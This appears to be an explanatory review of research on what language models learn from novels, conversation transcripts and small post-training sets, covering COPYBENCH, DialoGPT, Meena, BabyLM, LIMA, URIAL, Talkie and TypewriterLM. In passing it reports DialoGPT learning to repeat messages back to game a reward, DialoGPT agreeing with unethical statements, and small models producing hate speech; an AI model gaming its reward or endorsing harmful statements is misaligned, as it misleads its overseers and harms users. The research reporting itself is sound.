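A person who has read *Pride and Prejudice* usually remembers the plot but few of the sentences. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested language models' memory of both wording and plot in *COPYBENCH*. To test wording, they gave a model 200 words of a copyrighted novel and checked whether the next 50 words it wrote closely matched the original. To test plot, they gave it an opening based on an event from a novel, asked for an original story, and counted how many of the novel's events and characters reappeared. They also asked it questions about novels.

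| Test | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly exact copies of the text | 0.2% | 10.5% | 0.2% |
| Stories repeating more than five events | 2.3% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| Stories reusing more than three characters | 4.5% | 15.6% | 4.2% |
| Score on questions about novels (out of 100) | 18.6 | 40.0 | 30.2 |

Post-training nearly eliminated exact copying by the larger model but lowered its score on the questions by only about a quarter. A model can evidently keep many facts about a novel even when it no longer recites the text. To separate wording from plot more directly, the researchers blocked the larger base model from producing long word sequences found in the books. Nearly exact copies fell from 10.5% to 0.6%, but the share of stories that repeated many events stayed at about 7%.

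Remembering a story's events comes closer to understanding it than remembering its sentences does, but the model may have learned the events as a list. Chen and colleagues took the events and characters for their tests from CliffsNotes, a series of study guides whose summaries state the plot outright. If the training corpus includes similar guides, a model could score well on these tests without connecting events in different chapters.

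The tests of events also give no credit for explaining why the events happen. A model that has a character sell a horse and later fail to plough a field gets credit for two events whether or not it treats the first as the cause of the second.

### Comparing known and unfamiliar books

Researchers can measure how much memory helps with reading by giving a model the same task on books it remembers and books it doesn't. Chang and colleagues did this with two tasks on 250-word passages. The model estimated when the book was first published and how much time passes in the scene, and the researchers compared its estimates of the passing time with human ones. They ranked the books by GPT-4's name cloze scores and compared results from the top and bottom of the ranking.

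| Task | Best-remembered books | Least-remembered books |
|---|---|---|
| Date of publication, ChatGPT's average error (top and bottom 10%) | 3.3 years | 29.8 years |
| Date of publication, GPT-4's average error (top and bottom 10%) | 0.6 years | 14.5 years |
| Time passing in the scene, GPT-4's correlation with people (top and bottom 10%) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Time passing in the scene, GPT-4's correlation with people (top and bottom 20%) | 0.47 | 0.46 |

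Memory helps a lot with dating a book, because a model that recognises *Pride and Prejudice* can supply the year. Recognising the book helps less with estimating how much time passes in a scene, because that varies from scene to scene. The gap between 0.50 and 0.27 could be due to chance, and it disappears when the researchers include more books. GPT-4 was only moderately good at this task, but it was about as good with unfamiliar novels as with well-known ones.

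This is encouraging evidence that models can read novels they don't remember, though it covers only one simple aspect of narrative and only models from 2023. A low name cloze score also doesn't prove that a model had never seen the book.

*Chronologic*, a more recent study, used little-known books and found no sign that remembering them helped the models. Restoring missing text and writing suitable dialogue apparently don't depend on recalling the particular book. But the benchmark's questions test knowledge of a historical period as well as understanding of a story.

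In later work, models still recall famous books better than obscure ones. *OWL* (2025) tests recall of world literature across languages, partly with the name cloze. Models did very well on *Alice* and *Of Mice and Men*, but their accuracy could fall almost to zero on less prominent books and on translations they had not seen.

*Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) collects six sets of tests about characters in television series, films and novels. In one, a model reads dialogue from a series without the speakers' names and has to identify who is talking. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 did about as well when told to answer purely from memory as without that instruction. When told to reason from personalities, relationships and events instead, they did about 10% worse.

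The researchers then changed the characters' names. Sheldon and Amy, from the comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, became Andrew and Sally, Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang, or P0 and P1. The Chinese names made it hardest for the models to recognise which work a passage came from. Across the six sets of tests, replacing names lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 45.2%. People's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, so the altered questions were still answerable.

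The drop shows that these models relied heavily on familiar names, but memorised lines may not explain all of it. People also use what they know about a character from earlier episodes, and a model that cannot tell that Andrew is Sheldon loses that knowledge along with any memorised lines. Jiang and Ferraro tried to compensate by giving the models short descriptions of the characters in the speaker task, but a few sentences leave out much of what viewers learn over several seasons.

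Changing a name doesn't alter the substance of the right answer, but changing an event can make it the opposite of what a model remembers. Suppose the novel about Tom's horse were as famous as *Alice*. Researchers could rewrite chapter three so that Tom lends the horse to a neighbour until spring, then ask whether he still owns it. A model answering from memory would say that he sold it, while one following the altered text would say that he still owns it. Asking the same question about an unfamiliar novel would show how often the model makes this mistake without a remembered plot to mislead it. The model could do worse on the famous novel than on the unfamiliar one.

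## Do conversation transcripts teach a model to converse?

A model trained on conversations learns to pick or write a plausible next reply. There is much less evidence that it learns to keep an exchange coherent over many turns or to clear up a misunderstanding, partly because few experiments have tested this. Some of the evidence comes from chatbots that companies trained on social media posts around 2020. The rest comes from much smaller models, whose training text researchers can control exactly.

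### Chatbots built from social media

In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained Microsoft models of up to 762 million parameters on 147 million Reddit exchanges, totaling 1.8 billion words. They expected chains of messages and replies to teach a model in finer detail which replies suit which messages. Judges compared single replies from the 345-million-parameter version with real Reddit replies. They rated the model's reply more relevant in 45% of comparisons and the real one in 47%. The gap was wider for informativeness, where they preferred the real reply by 51% to 45%.

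Such models often gave bland replies because they predicted what people usually write. Suppose 100 people answer the question "What did you do at the weekend?" If ten write "Not much" and the other ninety each write something different and more specific, "Not much" is still the most probable reply.

To avoid bland replies, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the message from the reply. They generated 16 candidate replies to each message and kept the one from which this second model could best predict the message. "Not much" could answer thousands of messages, so it scores badly. Judges found the chosen reply more relevant than the real human one in 48% of comparisons, and less relevant in 43%. The researchers suspect this is because many real Reddit replies are erratic or refer to memes the judges didn't know. But when they used the same score as a reward for further training,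 the reply-writing model learned to repeat the message back, which makes the message very easy to predict.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, asked whether a larger model and more data would be enough for good conversation over many turns, without the hand-designed components of rival chatbots. They trained Meena, a Google model with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of social media conversations. Judges marked whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, and the final score averaged the two percentages. The second question was necessary because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, more often than DialoGPT (62%).

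In live chats of at least 14 turns, DialoGPT scored 48%, a version of Meena trained only to predict replies scored 72%, and people talking to each other scored 86%. The Google researchers had to write their own software for choosing DialoGPT's replies, which may have lowered its score. DialoGPT's near-human results on single replies therefore did not carry over to longer conversations.

About a third of the conversations with that version of Meena contained repetition towards the end. When one user asked whether it was lying, and then wrote that this made them sad, it answered both times that it would love to go to Japan. A plausible cause is that Meena continues its own words in a live chat but never did in training. Once it has repeated itself, another repetition becomes more probable. The researchers added a rule that discarded repetitive candidate replies, which accounts for most of the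 rise to the final system's score of 79%.

The method of choosing replies also mattered a great deal. When the researchers searched for Meena's most probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?", they got ten variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it" and "Why don't you like the ocean?" When they drew answers at random and then ranked them, they got one about snorkelling, moving to Hawaii and studying marine biology. Both methods used the same weights, so a dull chatbot may have learned more about conversation than its replies show.

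Across versions of Meena, how well the model predicted unseen conversations accounted for 93% of the variation in its live chat scores. All the versions were trained on the same social media conversations, so this shows that learning that text better improved the replies, but not that conversations are better training text than other kinds of text.

In the DialoGPT experiments, researchers started some models from GPT-2, which OpenAI had already pretrained on web pages, and others from random weights. Starting from GPT-2 increased the overlap between the smallest model's wording and real replies, but made little difference for the larger two. Apparently, a model can learn the wording of Reddit replies from a large enough collection of exchanges, without other text. But word overlap is a poor measure of how well a model converses, and Adiwardana and colleagues cite research in which it correlated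 badly with human judgements.

### Experiments on a child's scale

BabyLM, the competition described earlier, makes fairer comparisons practical. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits entrants to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, and lets them train on the text about ten times. Roughly 58% of the official 100-million-word corpus is conversation of some kind, calculated from the organisers' counts. This portion comes from the CHILDES recordings of children and their caregivers, film subtitles, the dialogue portion of the British National Corpus and a small set of telephone calls. The rest is children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia.

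Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank compared five kinds of text, including a sample of the BabyLM mixture, in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*. They trained small models from scratch on about 29 million words of each, using GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens. They tested grammar with Zorro, a set of minimal pairs of sentences on which guessing would score 50%. Their test of word meaning measures how closely a model's similarities between words match people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

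| Training text | Grammar, GPT-2 | Word meaning, GPT-2 | Grammar, RoBERTa | Word meaning, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| Synthetic dialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Film and TV subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

The mixture was best for GPT-2, and CHILDES (recorded speech with children) was worst or nearly worst in every column. GPT-2 learned about as much grammar from Wikipedia as from CHILDES or the synthetic dialogues, and RoBERTa learned more from Wikipedia than from CHILDES, so the results don't support the researchers' conclusion that conversational text seems essential for learning grammar. The large lead of synthetic dialogues with RoBERTa may be partly due to formatting, because the researchers used each whole conversation as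 one training example but cut the other texts into fixed-length blocks.

They also changed the order of the data. Presenting conversations with younger children first, as a child would hear them, gave GPT-2 no advantage. Trained on CHILDES, it scored 75.6% on grammar in age order, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order.

In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the utterances within each conversation, so that answers no longer followed their questions. GPT-2's grammar score fell from 78.3% to 77.3% when trained on CHILDES and hardly changed when trained on the synthetic dialogues. Scores varied between training runs by about as much as the CHILDES drop, so the drop is weak evidence that order matters for grammar. Shuffling did significantly lower the word-meaning scores of models trained on CHILDES.

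However, both tests involve only single sentences or pairs of words, so a model could learn a great deal about which replies follow which questions without improving on either.

### Choosing the right next turn

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) tested the links between turns more directly. They trained a 135-million-parameter model from scratch on 10 million words of CHILDES, cut into three-turn exchanges with at least two labelled speakers. In a typical exchange, the child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again.

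The researchers built a new test from exchanges outside the training data. Each item has a caregiver's utterance, the child's real reply and a random utterance by a child. For example, after "what is that?", the real reply is "it looks like a gun" and the random one is "you do it like that". The model succeeds if it gives the real reply a higher probability. Both replies are the same length, and the real one doesn't repeat any of the caregiver's words, so the model can't use length or repetition to identify it.

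The table compares the model with a baseline that the BabyLM organisers trained on the full BabyLM mixture. Guessing would score 50% on every test except the one on tracking objects.

| Test | Dialogue-only model | BabyLM baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, wide vocabulary (BLiMP) | 56.1% | 72.2% |
| Grammar, words found in CHILDES (Zorro) | 65.5% | 77.7% |
| Basic world knowledge (EWoK) | 50.2% | 51.9% |
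| Telling real words from invented ones | 40.3% | 57.2% |
| Tracking objects through a series of changes | 30.7% | 28.1% |
| Choosing the child's real reply | 64.3% | 58.1% |

The dialogue-only model did clearly better at choosing replies and worse on most other tests. Its small lead in tracking objects is weak evidence of a real advantage, because its score on that test fluctuated between 20% and 40% during training. Only its ability to choose replies kept improving throughout training. Its score on Zorro, a grammar test, peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined, so further training on the same short exchanges seems to have made its grammar somewhat worse.

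The six-point lead in choosing replies is evidence that transcripts teach something about how turns fit together. The lead may overstate their advantage over other text, because the transcript model had trained on exchanges in exactly the format of the test. The two models also differed in design, training method and amount of text. The researchers report no human score, and people would probably score well below 100%, because the real reply can be hard to pick out. For example, after a mother says "I think they just throw it on the side", the real reply is "you know what Mom?" and the random one is "I get this hole".

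Random replies also make the test easier in one respect, because a model can often reject them for being off topic or not answering a question. When Anna asks where the horse is, choosing "Sold" over "I get this hole" takes little understanding. To choose "Sold" over "In the stable", a model has to use earlier events, and three-turn exchanges give it almost no practice at that.

### Adding rewards

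Padovani and colleagues then tried to improve the model with two common post-training methods. For direct preference optimisation (DPO), they used 18,000 pairs of suitable and random replies. The suitable replies came from real children in one version and from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters in another.

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model wrote its own reply to a caregiver and received a reward for it. The researchers tried four rewards. Two measured how closely the reply matched one by Llama, one in wording and the other in meaning. The third was a rating from another language model, OLMo 2, and the fourth depended on the probability Llama assigned to the reply.

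| Further training | Choosing the real reply | Grammar (Zorro) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 65.5% |
| DPO, children's real replies | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| DPO, replies by Llama | 64.9% | 62.7% |
| PPO, matching wording | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| PPO, matching meaning | 61.1% | 64.7% |
| PPO, rating by OLMo 2 | 60.6% | 65.2% |
| PPO, probability according to Llama | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Only DPO with real replies clearly helped, and its training pairs had the same form as the test. When Llama wrote all the suitable replies, the model quickly learned to tell them from the random ones in training, but it barely got better at choosing real replies. It may have learned only to favour Llama's style, since all the random replies were spoken by children.

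None of the PPO rewards made the model better at choosing replies, even when its reward rose. By the end of the first pass, Llama assigned the model's replies about the same probability as the better half of Llama's own replies, but the model chose children's real replies slightly less often than before.

Matching a single reply is also a poor signal because most remarks have many good answers. The researchers had Llama answer "You're a nice girl" ten times, and its replies included "thank you, mom", "I'm nice too" and "I'm a bad girl". A model that gave one of these replies would get little credit for wording if the reference reply was a different one. The researchers describe the work as a pilot and did little tuning of the training settings, so the failure of these rewards isn't strong evidence against interactive learning.

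### Conversation or lessons?

In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) compared conversation with question-and-answer lessons as material for instruction tuning. They pretrained models with 100 and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words from the BabyLM corpus. They then tuned some copies on 38,802 pairs of turns from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, and others on 97,697 questions and answers that a Llama model had written from Simple English Wikipedia articles. Further copies trained on both sets, either mixed or one after the other.

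When the models got additional training for language-understanding tasks, copies tuned on Switchboard and the Wikipedia questions, one after the other, did somewhat better and more consistently than the pretrained models. Copies tuned only on Switchboard did worst among the tuned models and roughly matched models with no instruction tuning. On tests without additional training, the best copy was tuned only on the Wikipedia questions, but the results showed no clear trend for or against instruction tuning.

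This doesn't show that lessons teach conversation better than phone calls do. The Wikipedia set had about 18 million words, against 1.3 million for Switchboard, and Capone and colleagues did not test how well their models converse. They suggest that tuning may have made such small models better at following a conversation or answering questions but weakened their more general language ability. If so, these tests could detect the decline in general ability without detecting the improvement in those skills.

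### What transcripts leave out

The utterances in CHILDES are very short, and cutting the recordings into groups of three turns removes the earlier conversation. A model trained on them gets little practice with long sentences, rare words or references to something said ten minutes earlier. This accounts for part of the dialogue-only model's poor grammar score, since the model did much better on Zorro, which uses words found in CHILDES, than on BLiMP. But it still trailed the baseline by 12 points on Zorro.

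The transcripts also lack much of what the speakers can see. "What is it?" appears twice among the published examples from CHILDES. One child answers "a baby caterpillar!" and the other "I don't know!" Both replies make sense if the mother is holding something up. From her question alone, a model can learn that a noun phrase or an admission of ignorance is likely, but not why the first child mentioned a caterpillar.

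Researchers often remove more when they clean transcripts. Padovani and colleagues removed notes about anything other than words and replaced many unclear or incomplete utterances with the words the transcriber thought the speaker intended. They also split utterances at marked pauses. The cleaned transcripts give a model almost no evidence about hesitation, and less than the originals would about how speakers correct themselves.

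Other common filters probably remove some repairs entirely. Capone and colleagues discarded every entry of one or two words from their pretraining text, which would exclude "Which one?", the clarification request in the earlier example of the two boxes. For Meena, Google's researchers discarded messages that shared much of their wording with the message they answered. This is a sensible way to remove copied text, but it may also remove repairs in which people repeat each other's words to check they have understood.

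There is also a case for cleaning transcripts. Feng, Goodman and Frank suggest that false starts and garbled transcriptions may make natural speech worse training text for small models than synthetic dialogue. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments compares the same transcripts before and after a full clean-up. In their closest test, removing speaker labels from CHILDES lowered GPT-2's grammar score from 78.3% to 76.6% and left its word-meaning score unchanged. To test clean-up, researchers would need to train one model on raw transcripts and another on cleaned ones, then check whether each gives a correction a higher probability when it follows a misunderstanding than when it follows a clear remark.

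Pretraining includes no reward for being understood, and attempts to add one have had modest results. Padovani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that rewarded a small model for utterances unlikely to make a caregiver ask for clarification. The model produced fewer ungrammatical utterances but improved little or not at all on standard grammar tests. BabyLM ran a separate track for interactive training in 2025, but it drew few entries and none beat those in the ordinary track. The organisers have now merged the two tracks.

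### Evidence in favour of conversation

Some experiments have found better results from training on conversation. Padovani and colleagues report that in 2021 Philip Huebner and others trained a model with 5 million parameters on 5 million words of speech to children. On Zorro, it matched a 125-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion words. Padovani and colleagues also cite work in five languages in which models trained on speech to children, presented in a planned order, beat Wikipedia-trained models by more than 10% on grammar.

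Other studies they review found the opposite. Models trained on CHILDES did not reliably learn how English turns statements into questions, and Wikipedia was often the better source for grammar in English, French and German. Whether training on child-directed speech helps therefore seems to depend on the test and the training method. Both of Feng's models did better on grammar when trained on film subtitles than on Wikipedia, which suggests that dialogue in general doesn't share the weakness of CHILDES.

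In 2026, developers could still do well in BabyLM by moving away from natural conversation. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a language model to summarise the official English data and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Together with other changes, such as splitting text into single characters, this raised their score 11 points above their baseline, and their model ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it. A summary of a conversation usually contains few of its turns, so the result suggests that the competition rewards other things more than learning from conversational turns.

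*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the official 2026 tests for the English tracks, which cover grammar, world knowledge, tracking objects, reading comprehension, and similarity to human reading and word learning. None of these tests requires a model to hold a conversation.

Conversation transcripts evidently also teach models undesirable ways of talking. Choshen and colleagues report that entrants who did attempt longer exchanges struggled to sustain a conversation with a teacher model, because small models trained on the 2025 corpus sometimes produced hate speech. A later analysis found more toxic text in that corpus than in the corpora used to train larger models such as BERT, so the organisers released a filtered version. DialoGPT had a similar problem despite its blocklist, and could express agreement with unethical statements.

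### Much larger models

It is unclear how far these results apply to a large modern model. If 2.7% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens were conversational, matching one of the earlier estimates for web text, it would have trained on about 160 billion tokens of conversation, more than ten thousand times the amount in the CHILDES experiment. Such a model also trains on novels, encyclopedias and forum threads, so it can get from them the vocabulary and background knowledge that three-turn exchanges lack.

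This could make transcripts either more or less valuable. A model that already knows what caterpillars are and how children talk might learn more from the same exchange about the purpose of a question like "What is it?" But it may already have learned this from dialogue in novels, in which case transcripts would add little. Finding out would require training a large model on a corpus with conversation removed and then testing how well it converses.

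Some weaknesses of small models may disappear in larger ones. Capone and colleagues cite evidence that larger models don't lose general ability through instruction tuning the way their own seemed to. Choshen and colleagues note that models trained on the small amounts of text used in BabyLM struggle to learn a task from examples in the prompt, so researchers can't test them in the same ways as a large base model, whose dialogue ability they can examine directly.

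## How much conversational ability exists before a model is trained as an assistant?

A large base model can often answer a question or carry on a short conversation if the preceding text makes a reply the obvious continuation. Otherwise, it may follow a question with more questions. In 2023, two teams showed that a base model needs little help to act as an assistant. One fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, and the other put three examples in the prompt. Judges rated the results close to some commercial assistants of the time.

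Neither team tested long conversations in depth, and the kind of web text their models were trained on contains many questions and answers. Models pretrained only on old books and newspapers provide a stricter test, but developers used modern chatbots to teach the largest one to chat.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

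"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote most of the rest, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. They used no rewards or preference judgements.

Crowd workers then compared the model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

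None of the 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, so LIMA's longer conversations are better evidence of what it learned in pretraining. The researchers held ten live conversations with it and graded each response. They then trained a second version with 30 conversations added to the examples and repeated the test.

| | Single exchanges only | With 30 conversations added |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent responses | 45.2% | 76.1% |
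| Failed responses | 15 of 42 | 1 of 46 |

The first version could refer back to earlier turns, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. In one, it described how it would travel back in time to watch the first Moon landing. When the user asked for a fictional essay based on this, it repeated much of its answer and added comments on the limits of time machines. The second version wrote a story about meeting the royal adviser Imhotep in ancient Egypt.

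The second version still had trouble with a misunderstanding. It gave the story a title about ancient astronauts, and when the user objected that the story had no astronauts or aliens, the model agreed but kept defending the title.

Thirty conversations are far too few to teach a model what a story is, or what "it" refers to in a request like "turn it into a story", so most of that must have come from pretraining. The thirty conversations could plausibly have taught it that a user's second message is usually about the first answer. But the ten test conversations are a small sample, and the researchers graded them themselves.

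The result also doesn't show which pretraining text produced the conversational ability. Twenty of the 30 added conversations were edited comment chains from Stack Exchange. Pretraining data from the web may include many similar chains, so LIMA's ability may come more from forums than from novels or transcripts of speech.

### Three examples in a prompt

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did not change the base model's weights. They first measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of words. They had the assistant version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, then gave the base model each prompt with the answer up to each token and checked how highly it ranked the assistant's next token.

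The assistant's token was also the base model's most likely token 77.7% of the time, and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. Words that carried the facts of an answer mostly stayed the same. The largest changes were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they came mostly near the beginning of the answer.

This comparison makes the base model look more like an assistant than it is, because the base model always continues from the assistant's own words. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% is about 16 tokens that the base model would be unlikely to choose. If one of those tokens is the word that begins an answer instead of a second question, the base model may never reach the rest of the answer on its own. Lin and colleagues report that base models repeat questions, invent new ones or add background instead of answering.

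They then tried to get base models to answer questions by using a prompt called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three example questions with answers. The example answers restate the question in a friendly way, list detailed points where that suits the question, and end with a summary. The table shows average scores out of 5, given by ChatGPT for safety and by GPT-4 for everything else.

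| Base model | Question in a simple template | With URIAL | Developer's assistant version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Examples with plain, short answers raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18, so most of URIAL's improvement came from the description of the assistant and the style of the answers. The base model could evidently produce that style after seeing it in the prompt, though the judge probably gives higher scores to answers written that way.

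For longer conversations, Lin and colleagues added the earlier exchanges to the prompt. They suggest that an assistant's conversational ability may come largely from its base model, but their evidence is a case study. They don't recommend replacing post-training with URIAL everywhere, since tasks such as coding and mathematics may still need post-training.

### Good style and wrong answers

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tests what else 1,000 examples can teach. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a base model on LIMA's general examples and others on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics problems or multi-step reasoning questions. The specialised copies did much better at their tasks than the general one.

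LIMA's examples had therefore not brought out everything the base model could do, or quickly learn to do, in mathematics. This shows that learning an assistant's style isn't enough to make full use of pretraining, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, because 1,000 problems are also too few to teach mathematics from nothing.

The same experiment casts more doubt on how the two 2023 teams measured success. When GPT-4o compared answers to the mathematics problems, it preferred the LIMA-style model's more often, even though many were wrong. Judges could make the same mistake about conversation, preferring a friendly, well-organised reply that misses what the other person meant.

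### A chatbot from before 1931

A recent base model may already have learned to act as an assistant from the chatbot text in its corpus. Vintage models largely avoid this problem because their training text predates chatbots.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released the vintage model Talkie in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The novels should contain plenty of conversation, but none between a person and a computer.

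They also trained a modern twin on the web corpus FineWeb, using the same design and amount of computation. The twin scored higher on standard tests on average, but the two models were similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

Levine and colleagues did not compare the twins in conversation. If they gave both the same post-training and then tested them in long chats, the difference would show how much web text contributes. Instead, they report in detail how they turned Talkie alone into a chatbot:

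1. They made pairs of requests and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They fine-tuned the base model on these pairs in a simple chat format.
2. They generated new prompts, some of which asked Talkie to continue a conversation over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Talkie's responses, and direct preference optimisation made the better ones more probable. On prompts kept out of training, the judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
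3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with Talkie, selected some of them, and fine-tuned Talkie on those.

The 2.0 rating is probably the best indication of what Talkie could do after learning only from old text, because it comes from the start of the second step. But it measures how well Talkie followed many kinds of instructions, so it isn't a score for conversation.

The second step makes it harder to attribute the improvement to pretraining. Claude didn't write Talkie's responses at this stage, but it judged them by a modern idea of a good reply. After this training, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters responded in numbered lists. Claude both guided the training and gave the reported rating, so some of the rise may reflect its preferences.

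In the third step, Talkie practised conversation with a modern assistant, so its final ability to chat over several turns can't be credited to text from before 1931 alone. In a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) regards the base model, but not the chat version, as built only on out-of-copyright text. He adds that Mr. Chatterbox, a smaller vintage model, also needed conversations written by modern models.

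Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope to use vintage base models as judges in future. They would still have no real examples of what they want to produce because, as Underwood and colleagues point out, nobody in 1914 talked with a questioner from the twenty-first century.

Talkie's *Chronologic* scores suggest that post-training made it better at responding without making it better at predicting period text.

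Some later text also got into Talkie's corpus. The 7-billion-parameter version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the larger one learned some facts about the Second World War and the United Nations. Such facts can come from misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. A few pages about the United Nations wouldn't teach a model to chat, but a filter that misses them could also miss modern dialogue.

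Bad scans create the opposite problem, because they may keep a model from learning what the historical text could teach. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. In their example from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software garbles Dorothy's name and scatters stray symbols through her speech. Errors like these damage the quotation marks and names that show who is speaking. If Talkie loses track of a conversation, poor transcription may be as much a cause as the lack of web chat in its training data.

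### A chatbot from 1913

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to keep modern language out of post-training as well. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. One collection of digitised books from Harvard's library supplies about 98% of the text. British parliamentary debates, London court proceedings and a small collection of early dialogues together supply about 0.4%, calculated from the token counts. Most of the conversation in the corpus must therefore come from books.

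The researchers took every training response from a historical document and applied a strict rule to its vocabulary. If V(p) is the set of words in a source passage p, and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", every word in the response had to belong to

V(p) ∪ A

with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors. Any number in the response also had to appear in the passage.

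If the passage reads "Tom sold the horse to a neighbour in March," the response "He sold the horse in March" would pass, but "He transferred ownership in March" would fail, even though people in 1913 used both "transferred" and "ownership." The rule is stricter than any single response requires, but it keeps a modern model from gradually bringing in its own vocabulary.

With this rule, they produced 1,000 single exchanges modelled on LIMA and added 30 longer dialogues. Fifteen came from catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers, and from literary exchanges by authors such as Lucian and Dickens. The other fifteen came from *Hansard*, the parliamentary record, with the assistant's part taken word for word from speeches of the 1850s and 1860s.

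Catechisms and parliamentary exchanges are odd examples for a chatbot to learn from. A catechism has a fixed answer to every question, so it gives a model little practice in dealing with a confused reply. A minister answering an opponent in Parliament may want to avoid the question. Still, these dialogues contain no replies written by modern assistants, and they show a model how a second question can build on an earlier answer.

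TypewriterLM's post-training had some modern influence. Claude Opus wrote the requests that go with the 1,000 historical responses, and a language model helped choose which responses to keep. For a larger set of 287,860 pairs, the researchers fine-tuned TypewriterLM to write the requests, but a language model again filtered the results.

One test compared TypewriterLM with GPT-1900, a vintage model tuned on responses that modern models had written freely. On 376 prompts suitable for historical models, GPT-4o-mini chose TypewriterLM's response over GPT-1900's 46.5% of the time when TypewriterLM was trained on the small set, and 42.0% of the time when it was trained on the larger set. Historical responses can evidently teach a model to answer requests nearly as well as GPT-1900 does. But TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, which may have made up for weaker post-training.

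On 263 prompts whose instructions a program can check, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900. The version trained on the small set did worse than Talkie on all four measures.

None of these tests involves a conversation of several turns. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of LIMA with and without the 30 dialogues, but Luo and colleagues don't make that comparison. Their results are evidence that a model trained almost entirely on old books can learn to answer a question, but it is still unclear whether it can handle follow-up questions.

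### Answering instead of continuing

Luo and colleagues also tested several vintage models on historical events. They described an event from before each model's cutoff date and asked for an explanation and the year. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acting as judge, found at least one correct detail in the answer that wasn't in the question.

| Model | Base | After post-training |
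|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 6.1% | 20.5% |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 6.1% | 20.3% |

For TypewriterLM, these percentages amount to about 35 of 576 events before post-training and 118 after. It is unlikely that 1,030 short examples on all sorts of subjects taught it about roughly 80 more events. More likely, the base model had already learned about many of them but didn't answer the question.

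The two TypewriterLM versions also score almost the same, although one was trained on nearly 280 times as many examples. This fits the idea that a model can learn to answer from very few examples. The version with more examples did score higher, 6.2% against 3.6%, under a stricter standard that also required the correct year. Some correct details could be lucky guesses, and a model that writes an answer has more chances to guess right than one that drifts off topic.

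Post-training also gives a model a clear way to end its turn. In a novel, a closing quotation mark and the next speaker's name show that a turn has ended, and on a forum a new username usually does. Zhou and colleagues ended every turn in LIMA's examples with a special token that had no previous meaning for the base model. The model then had to learn when to produce the token, which is easier if it can already predict well where a reply should end.

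### Checking understanding

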